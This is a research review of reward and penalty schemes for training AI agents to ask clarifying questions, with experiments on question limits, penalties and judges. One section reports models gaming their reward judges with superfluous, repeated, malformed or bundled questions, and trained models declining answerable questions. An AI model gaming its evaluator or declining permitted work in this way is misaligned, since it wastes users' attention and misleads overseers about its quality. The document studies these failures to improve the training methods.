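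The agent could still ask more questions when a task called for it. After training on finding code, it asked 1.8 questions per task on full programming tasks with vague descriptions, compared with 0.1 for the original model. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%.

The results with people were less encouraging. In a study with 33 participants, the trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the original model, but solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70%. Participants rated it higher overall, at 3.75 against 3.45, and found the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. The bonus may be partly why the extra questions rarely changed whether the agent succeeded, since it rewards an easy question even when the answer is useless. On these rewards alone, asking a first question increases the agent's expected reward whenever the question has more than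 a two-thirds chance of being easy.

### How likely a question must be to help

Other researchers reward relevant questions, which encourages an agent to ask when a question is likely enough to be relevant, rather than when asking is valuable enough. Trinh and colleagues did this with HiL-Bench, a set of 300 database and programming tasks. Each task has three to five gaps that the agent can't fill alone, such as an undefined cutoff or two contradictory instructions. GPT-5.5 scored highest of ten existing models, with 53% on the benchmark's measure, the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

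Trinh and colleagues considered this measure too sparse to train on directly. They instead gave the agent +0.3 for each question about an open gap and −0.1 for any other question, plus a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. If a question has a chance *q* of being relevant, the first two rewards favour asking when

0.3*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0

or when *q* is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, each relevant question also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 15%.

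The measure itself is often stricter. If every relevant question fills a different gap, the harmonic mean is twice the number of gaps filled, divided by the number of questions plus the number of gaps. One more question then raises the score only if its chance of being relevant is more than half the current score. For an agent that scores 60%, that chance must be above 30%.

The reward and the measure can therefore rank agents differently. In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks two relevant questions and stops earns a reward of 1.1 and scores 67% on the measure. An agent that fills all four gaps but also asks ten irrelevant questions earns 1.2 and scores 44%. There is a case for the reward's ranking, because an agent can't complete the task with any gap still open, but few people would want to answer ten irrelevant questions.

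The lenient reward didn't lead to excessive questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 new tasks from each domain. Precision and recall both rose, and the model completed more tasks, although the reward included nothing for completing them. Training on database tasks also improved results on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less. However, every task had at least three gaps, so the results don't show whether the trained model would refrain from asking questions when a task description is complete.

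*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) puts a much heavier penalty on not asking. Its benchmark, AskBench, takes exam questions and either removes details or adds false claims. During the information-gathering turns, the model scores −2 for answering, −0.8 for a question that addresses none of the missing details, 0.8 for one that addresses some of them, and 1 for one that addresses all of them. On the last turn, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that asks a useless question and then answers wrongly gets −1.8 in total, so asking scores better than answering early even when the question is unlikely to help.

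On questions with missing details, the training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 33.2% to 61.5%. The model obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. The share of conversations in which it kept asking after it had everything rose only from 0.3% to 3.0%. A second model, trained to correct false claims, kept asking after it had everything in 46.3% of conversations on that type of task.

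Both models also became more likely to ask questions about clear tasks. On a separate test, the original model answered every clear task directly, while the two trained models did so for 62.5% and 50%. All the reported rates are multiples of one eighth, so the test probably included very few clear tasks, but the decline is what one would expect from the reward. In every version of its training, *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) found a similar trade-off between asking while information is missing and stopping once the task is done.

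*PACT* (2026), a method for robots that assist people, uses a more balanced reward. The robot gets 1 for acting alone when that is right and −1 when it is wrong. It gets 1 − *c* for a needed question and −*c* for a needless one, where *c* is the penalty for asking. The robot should ask when the chance that a question is needed exceeds (1 + *c*)/3, which is about 37% for a penalty of 0.1. Even without a penalty, the threshold is 33%, because asking gives up the possible reward for acting alone.

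Liang and colleagues tested what happens when the penalty changes. On an unanswerable question, their model earns 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 if it correctly states what is missing. On an answerable one, it earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty for declining. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering an answerable question correctly and an 80% chance of stating correctly what is missing from an unanswerable one. Declining an unanswerable question then earns 0.86 on average. If *u* is the chance that the question is unanswerable, the model should decline when

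0.86*u* > (1 − *u*)(0.6 + penalty)

The second column of the table gives the resulting thresholds, and the others give the measured results.

| Penalty for wrongly declining | Declines if *u* is above | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined | Missing information correctly stated | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% |
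| 0.5 | 56% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 65% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% |

Without a penalty for declining, the model declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered. Declining makes sense when a question is difficult, because trying is likely to earn little and declining loses nothing. The first half unit of penalty produced most of the change. Doubling the penalty improved results on both the questions the model could answer and those it couldn't. A higher threshold for declining can't do that alone, so either the larger penalty helped the model distinguish between the two kinds of question or the improvement was due to chance.

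The model also needed examples to learn what to ask for. Without supervised training at the start, it still declined 65.1% of unanswerable questions, but it correctly stated what was missing in only 8.5%.

### How models exploit rewards for good questions

A reward for good questions needs a judge, usually another language model, and training can produce questions that score well without helping anyone. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models against a small judge, and the models produced superfluous clarifying questions, along with long monologues and needless reaffirmations. Better filters and a length-based reward prevented some of this but led to new tricks. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

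A small judge can still be useful if it is strict. Liang and colleagues trained with a conservative judge and evaluated the results with a different, stronger model, o4-mini. A model that had only learned to score well with the first judge would probably have done badly with the second.

The judge also shouldn't change along with the model. When Li and colleagues used the model in training as the judge in CIGAsk, instead of a frozen copy, the share of ambiguous queries the model asked about fell from 87% to 23%, and its answer score after asking fell from 76.8 to 35.9. A shifting standard is the more likely explanation. The model probably wasn't inflating its own scores, because the average reward barely rose during training.

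Judges are more reliable when their task is narrow. The HiL-Bench judge only decides whether a question matches one of the listed gaps, with 97% precision and 91% recall. The AskBench judge also has to assess which details each question addresses. Zhao, Fang and Cheng compared three judges, which agreed on 96% to 98% of final answers but only 60% to 80% of earlier turns, where the reward for questions applies.

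Models trained with CIGAsk sometimes wrote questions that didn't really ask anything, either because they answered the question themselves or because they restated the query as a statement. Li and colleagues subtract 0.3 for malformed questions. The ambiguity bonus also helped. Without it, the share of questions that failed in these ways roughly doubled.

An agent can gain reward by repeating questions if the reward formula doesn't account for the agent's earlier questions. In AskBench's formula, a second question about the same missing detail adds another 0.8, which may help explain why the trained models kept asking. HiL-Bench treats a question as irrelevant if the agent has already filled that gap, so the agent loses 0.1 instead of gaining 0.3. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) subtracts its wasted-turn penalty whenever a question brings no progress. Neither of the last two papers tested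 its rule separately, though precision did rise in HiL-Bench. Sun and colleagues' reward has no such rule, and some participants in their study complained about repeated questions and about an agent that went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

Bundling several questions into one message becomes a problem when the reward grows with the number of details covered. AskBench gives its highest question reward to a question that covers everything at once, so a model can score well by asking a long list. HiL-Bench credits each question with resolving at most one gap and rejects questions that are too broad, such as a general request for implementation details. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* rewards questions that bring in more information but caps the reward for each question. These restrictions also discourage bundles that spare people interruptions, so a designer could allow bundles in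 training and limit them in deployment.

A model can also ask for something it already knows or could look up. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which trains models to ask about ambiguous images, compares the wording of the model's question with that of the user's request and lowers the reward if they are too similar. This catches questions that repeat the request but not ones that rephrase it. Sun and colleagues give their highest penalty to questions that would make the user do the agent's work. In simulation, such questions stayed negligible with the penalty and became more common without it. With real people, however, the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the original model, partly because the simulated user had misjudged what people find difficult.

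A more direct test is whether the question improved the result. From the same point in a conversation, CLEAT runs the task several times with a particular question and several times without it. The question gets credit only for the difference, so it gets no credit if the model already knows the answer, or if the answer is informative but irrelevant to the task. Using this difference to choose which questions to try in training improved scores in all six settings compared with unguided training, while choosing by the amount of information lowered them in two. But the method has to replay the same conversation with the same user repeatedly, which is easy with a simulated user and hardly possible with a real one.

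## Experiments that compare the charges

Few experiments have compared the charges directly, and the two that come closest seem at first to contradict each other. A study from October 2026 limited how many questions eight language models could ask and concluded that only a hard limit reliably controls how often they ask. A study from 2021 trained a machine under a hard limit, a fixed penalty and an adjustable penalty. The fixed penalty did best, and the hard limit failed badly in one case.

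### Limits of one, two and three questions

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues used eight language models as customer-service agents for a retailer, an airline, a telecom company and an online shop. Each model attempted each of 382 tasks three times. Another language model, GPT-5.5, played the customer, who started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The agents received no special training for this. Their prompt stated the limit, and software enforced it.

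To calculate the effort that questions demand of the customer, which the researchers call attention cost, a language model acting as judge rates each optional question for readability, from 0 to 20, and for value, from 0 to 10. The question then costs

1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A clear and useful question with ratings of 16 and 8 incurs a charge of 1.4 units. A muddled question about a price the agent could have looked up, with ratings of 10 and 1, incurs a charge of 2.4. The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a sensible question doesn't lose marks if the reply doesn't help.

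For the human check, two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations. In half of the pairs, one conversation had more questions, and the annotators judged it more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. In the other half, both conversations had the same number of questions. There, the judge's value rating alone matched the annotators' choices almost as often as the full attention cost did (73.6% against 75%), while readability alone matched them 57.3% of the time. The fatigue apparently comes mostly from questions that didn't need asking. The check somewhat favors the measure, because the pairs with equal numbers of questions all differed by at least half a unit of attention cost, and the annotators read transcripts rather than answering questions during their own work.

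These are the averages over all models and settings, with the reward on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Limit | Questions per conversation | Attention cost | Cost saved | Reward | Share of asking's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 0% |
| One | 0.84 | 1.19 | 73% | 42.3 | 49% |
| Two | 1.45 | 2.13 | 52% | 45.4 | 71% |
| Three | 1.90 | 2.84 | 36% | 46.6 | 80% |
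| Unlimited | 2.84 | 4.42 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% |

The last column is the most important. Agents with a limit kept 86% to 94% of the total reward, but they would have earned most of that without asking for help.

The table also shows the gain from relaxing the limit on questions. The first permitted question adds 6.9 points, the second 3.1 and the third 1.2, and removing the limit altogether adds another 2.8.

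Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much reward the customer would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. Zhang and colleagues put the break-even point between a limit and unlimited asking at about two points of reward per unit. For tasks that either succeed or fail, that is equivalent to answering 50 units' worth of questions to save one task from failing. Based on the averages in the table, unlimited asking is best for a customer who values a unit at less than about 1.8 points, a limit of two between 1.8 and 3.3, a limit of one between 3.3 and 5.8, and no questions above that. A limit of three is hardly ever the best choice for the average model.

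The savings are smaller if we also count exempt exchanges, such as identity checks. There were more than three such exchanges per conversation, and if each counts as one unit, the limits save 38%, 27% and 17%.

Attention use also depends on the simulated customer's instructions. In a smaller test with two models, the researchers restored the benchmarks' original instructions for the customer. Unlimited asking then used 47% less attention with GPT-6-Astra and 24% less with GPT-4.1. A limit of two still halved attention use for GPT-4.1 without lowering its average reward, and a limit of one cut it by 39% for GPT-6-Astra with a loss of 2.5 points.

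### Comparing policies at equal cost

An agent that asks less will usually earn less, so rewards alone are a poor measure of the quality of its questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare policies at equal cost. For example, if a new policy costs 1.66 units per conversation, its cost is halfway between those of a limit of one and a limit of two. Choosing between those limits by coin toss before each conversation would cost the same on average and earn about 43.9 points. If the new policy earns more than that, it asks better questions. The same method can be used to compare policies at an equal number of questions.

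The researchers tried two alternatives to a limit. One was a prompt that told the agent that every question takes the user's time and attention, and that it should ask only when it could not otherwise proceed. The prompt reduced the workload cost by 16% and the reward by 2.4 points. That is a loss of about 3.4 points per unit of cost saved, nearly twice the rate for a limit of two or three. At equal workload cost, the agent earned 0.8 points less with the prompt than with limits, though this difference is within the margin of error.

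The other alternative, a value-of-information gate, is the closest the study comes to a fixed penalty. It adapts the method of Dong and colleagues, but estimates how much a reply would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation of the request, rather than how much it would improve the result. The agent asks the best question if the expected rise exceeds 0.2686.

With this gate, the attention cost rose by 4% and the reward fell by 2 points. The gate failed to reduce the cost, partly because it rarely rejected a question. In a sample of its decisions, 82% of the estimates exceeded the threshold. Confirmations and suggestions also bypassed it entirely, and in three of the four settings a question that it rejected repeatedly went to the customer anyway.

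In a follow-up with three GPT models, the researchers closed these gaps and raised the threshold. The number of questions fell from 3.40 per conversation to 1.73 at a threshold of 0.50, and to 0.44 at 0.65. A strict enough charge therefore does control how often an agent asks, so the claim that only a hard limit can do so is too strong. However, the designer can't tell from the charge beforehand how many questions the agent will ask.

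The gate also selected questions poorly. At equal cost, the two stricter versions earned 4.2 and 3.0 points less than simple limits. Under the same hard limits as the other agents, the version with the original threshold asked just as many questions but earned 4.6 points less at equal cost. Among the questions the gate approved, its estimates did not correlate with the judge's ratings of value. Changing the threshold cannot fix this because the gate measures uncertainty rather than task reward.

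### Different limits for different models

Individual models differed widely from the average. The table shows how much each gained from unlimited asking, and which setting (a limit of one, two or three, or no limit) was best for a customer who values a unit of attention at three points.

| Model | Reward gained by asking | Attention cost | Points per unit | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 23.0 | 2.95 | 7.8 | 3 |
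| Grok-4.6 | 29.7 | 4.08 | 7.3 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6 | 4.49 | 3.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 | 4.29 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.5 | 7.75 | 1.9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.5 | 3.31 | 0.8 | 1 |

The models whose questions help most should be allowed to ask the most. On the telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points from 1.6 questions per conversation, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from 5.7 questions.

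Some of the models in the lower half arguably should not ask at all. GPT-4.1 scores 38.0 without questions and about 39.5 with a limit of one question, but the attention this takes is worth about 3.9 points to the same customer. Grok-4.3 also loses more than it gains by asking. The researchers did not include a limit of zero when they picked the best setting for each model.

Setting the limit separately for each model added only 0.9 points over the best common limit, after subtracting the value of attention. The ranking also depends on how much the customer values attention. When a unit of attention is worth one point, six of the eight models do best with no limit. When it is worth ten points, every model does best with a limit of one.

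### A research task where limits did not pay

Limits did much worse on a research task. Five of the models had to identify something by searching a collection of documents, starting from a deliberately vague description. The simulated user could give 2 to 20 further clues, one per question. Averaged over limits from one to eight, the attention cost fell by only 15.6%, while the reward fell from 32.7 to 29.6.

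By these figures, the agents lost about seven points for each unit saved, compared with about two in customer service. Few users would want that trade. The loss was probably larger because only the user had the clues and the agent could not collect several in one message, so a limit had fewer routine questions to remove.

### Checking questions against memory

A limit controls how many questions an agent asks but not which ones. Zhang and colleagues added a review step meant to help the agent choose better questions. The model checks each proposed question against a record of the user's replies and a summary of the task so far, and can block or replace it.

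Under the same limits, the review saved another 12.7% of the attention cost and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge rated 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those rated 8 or above. At equal attention cost, the reward was about the same as with a limit alone. The agent stopped asking some pointless questions, which was pleasant for the customer, but did not replace them with better ones.

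Much of the review's benefit came from its memory. When the researchers took away both the record and the summary, the review removed good and bad questions alike. With the summary alone, it still removed bad questions at a higher rate than good ones. In telecom conversations with GPT-6-Astra, 36% of the questions about the customer's phone line were repeats when the review had no memory. Giving the review a longer stretch of the conversation cut this to 18%, and the stored record cut it to 1%.

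The improvement in question value is less certain than the saving. When the researchers had Grok-4.6 rescore a sample of questions, its scores showed a gain of 0.7 points out of 100, which could be chance, compared with 3.5 points from the original judge. Grok-4.6 also agreed with human annotators less often than the original judge did, but the researchers had developed the scoring instructions using the original judge, which gave it an advantage.

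In the online shop, the review often mistook product options for the shopper's preferences, and it also reduced how much the agent learned. Each shopper had about seven requirements that the opening request left out, such as a size or a maximum price. Agents with a limit but no review learned 28.3% of these on average, and agents with both learned 22.6%.

Even with no limit on asking, agents learned only 31.1% of what the shopper wanted. The limits lowered that by three percentage points, which is small compared with the more than two thirds that agents failed to learn without limits.

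### A machine that overrides a pilot

In the older study, *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021), a pilot flies a simulated spacecraft with a machine copilot. At every step, the copilot sees the pilot's chosen action and either lets it through or substitutes its own. Pilots dislike losing control, so the copilot should step in rarely.

Here the person runs the task and the machine steps in, which reverses the roles in an agent's request for help, but the decision has the same form. The copilot should override the pilot when the expected gain over the pilot's own action exceeds the charge.

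The copilot has an easier job, though, because it knows both actions before it decides, while an agent must decide whether to ask before it sees the answer. An override also takes none of the pilot's time, so the study provides no evidence about queues or careless replies.

Tan and colleagues trained copilots under three charges. Under the hard limit, the copilot could see a counter and was penalized for trying to override after it reached zero. The fixed penalty applied to every override. The adjustable penalty was a multiplier that rose when the copilot's override rate was above a target and fell when it was below.

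The pilots were programs. One never touched the controls, one repeated its previous action 80% of the time, one acted at random 25% of the time, and one only steered towards the landing site. The researchers also tested a pilot that sometimes acted at random in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* They tried many settings of each charge, such as 13 penalties and 16 limits for the spacecraft, and trained ten copilots at each setting. They then compared which charge let copilots reach a given score with the fewest overrides, much as Zhang and colleagues compare policies at an equal number of questions.

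The fixed penalty gave the best return for the overrides it used. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copilot came close to the best possible score while overriding 21% of the player's actions. In a small grid world, the player had to reach a goal worth 10 points and avoid water that took away 10. Under a high penalty, the copilot stepped in only when the player was about to walk into the water. Under lower penalties, it also corrected moves that merely wasted time.

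The hard limit did about as well as an earlier method with most of the spacecraft's pilots, and worse than either penalty. It failed with the pilot that kept repeating its previous action, because that pilot took far longer to land. A limit of 100 overrides covers half the steps of a 200-step flight but only a tenth of a 1,000-step one. The copilot could see how many overrides it had left, but that doesn't help much if there are simply too few. (An allowance that grows with the length of the task would have been a fairer competitor.)

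With the adjustable penalty, scores were high and overrides frequent whatever the target. Even with targets of 0%, 10% and 20%, the copilot raised the score well above what the pilot achieved alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method can't serve a person who wants very few interventions, because the copilot still overrides whenever the benefit exceeds the current penalty.

That explanation is incomplete, because the penalty is supposed to keep rising until the override rate meets the target. With a target of zero, every override raises the penalty and nothing lowers it. If the copilot was still overriding at the end of training, the penalty had probably not risen far enough, or the copilot had not yet adjusted to it. With higher targets, the published update rule lets the penalty fall below zero, so a copilot that stays under its target for long enough could start to earn a reward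 for overriding. These are faults in how the researchers applied the multiplier, and a better-tuned one might have met its targets.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Tan and colleagues applied their penalty to a trained policy. Over a million training steps, the copilot learned how much an override was worth in each situation, so the penalty was weighed against good estimates. The gate in the customer-service study compared its threshold with probabilities that an untrained model generated on the spot. Both methods need calibrated values, but the untrained model's probabilities were not even in the right order.

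Prompted models may also respond to a penalty in ways its designer did not intend. In tests by Berant and colleagues, even Gemini 3 Flash, which did ask less when the penalty was higher, too often resorted to giving several answers at once, which lowered its reward.

The amount of tuning also differed. The fixed penalty that succeeded in 2021 was the best of 13, each tested over ten training runs, and Tan and colleagues warn that choosing a penalty requires a full understanding of the reward function. The gate in the main customer-service experiment had a single threshold, which nobody had tuned for the task.

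Most importantly, the two studies judge success differently. Tan and colleagues want the highest return for a given number of interventions, and a penalty is good at that because it lets the number vary with need. Zhang and colleagues recommend a hard limit because they want to control the number itself. A fixed penalty can therefore be the best charge by Tan's standard but a poor one by Zhang's. Each study's tasks also suited the charge that did best in it. Customer-service conversations raised about three questions each, so a single limit fitted most of them fairly well. It would have suited the flights less well, because some took several times as many steps as others.

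The results are compatible because neither study fairly tested the method that did best in the other. Zhang and colleagues did not train an agent with a penalty, and no one was asked a question in the study by Tan and colleagues.

### Later experiments

Some later work trains one system under more than one charge, but not to ask people questions. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) replaces a hard limit on interventions with a penalty. Every method with the hard limit necessarily stayed within it, while the penalty didn't guarantee that the agent would. The agent with the penalty also couldn't see how much of its allowance remained, so the comparison changes two things. *TARC* (2025) trains a robot controller with either a fixed charge per query or a multiplier meant to produce a set query rate. A higher fixed charge leads to fewer queries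 on average, but only the multiplier lets the designer choose the number.

Experiments with AI advisers usually combine charges instead of comparing them. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to decide when a cheap model should consult a stronger one, with a fixed penalty per consultation and a maximum of four per task. On a set of programming tasks, the cheap model solved 18% alone and the stronger one 62%. With consultations, the cheap model solved 48% at about half the cost of using the stronger model throughout, a better trade-off than consulting at random moments at a similar rate. The researchers also derived policies for two higher penalties, but they did so from attempts recorded under the original penalty, without training again.

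A method for choosing when to ask for help can look successful until it is compared with a simpler method that asks equally often. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) presents a gate that calls an adviser only when a cautious estimate of the advice's value exceeds the charge for asking. The gate also operates under a hard limit. In one simple game, it made about 80 calls over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 for an agent that always asked, and scored slightly better than an agent that never asked. But an agent that made the same number of calls as early as possible did equally well, and random timing was clearly worse than the gate in only one of four comparisons. The benefit came from asking a small number of questions, and the gate's choice of when to ask added little or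 nothing.

### Real users

Experiments with real people have compared trained systems with untrained ones, or one rule for interrupting with another, but not different charges. The most useful here is *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), in which 76 people described a picture to an assistant, which asked questions and then wrote the instructions for an image generator. Participants could answer up to 15 questions and stop whenever they liked. They answered 2.81 questions per picture from a trained assistant and 4.90 from the same model before training, and the trained assistant's pictures were closer to the original.

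The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and each conversation took more reading and writing in total. The conversations still finished sooner, in 440 seconds instead of 534. Counting only the questions would have overstated the saving in effort.

The researchers also trained the assistant in two ways that resemble different limits. One version always got a fixed number of answers from a simulated user, equal to the number of missing details. The other faced a user who might stop at any point. The second version did not noticeably learn to ask its best questions first, although one would expect it to. With impatient simulated users, it recovered 65.9% of the missing details, compared with 69.1% for the first version. When the assistants could decide when to stop, both stopped too early and recovered less.

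In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues had people supervise an exploring robot that requested help under different rules. The learned rule caused fewer unnecessary alerts than a fixed threshold on the robot's progress. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) again used the simulated spacecraft with human pilots. Its copilot has no penalty or limit to tune, and overrides the pilot only when its action is better for every goal the pilot might have. Participants found this the easiest way to fly and felt almost as much in control as when flying alone. The paper also reports that IDA performed better than the method of Tan and colleagues.

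None of these experiments trains one agent to ask people questions under all four charges, with the settings adjusted so that each charge leads to the same number of questions. None includes a workload cost.

The main comparison used simulated customers, which probably makes limits look worse than they are. The simulated customers answered a tenth question as carefully as the first. Real customers tire and answer less carefully, so unlimited asking would lose some of its benefit. A limit of two questions kept 71% of the benefit of unlimited asking. If fatigue reduced that benefit by 29%, and people still answered two questions carefully, the limit would earn as much reward while using half as much of their attention.
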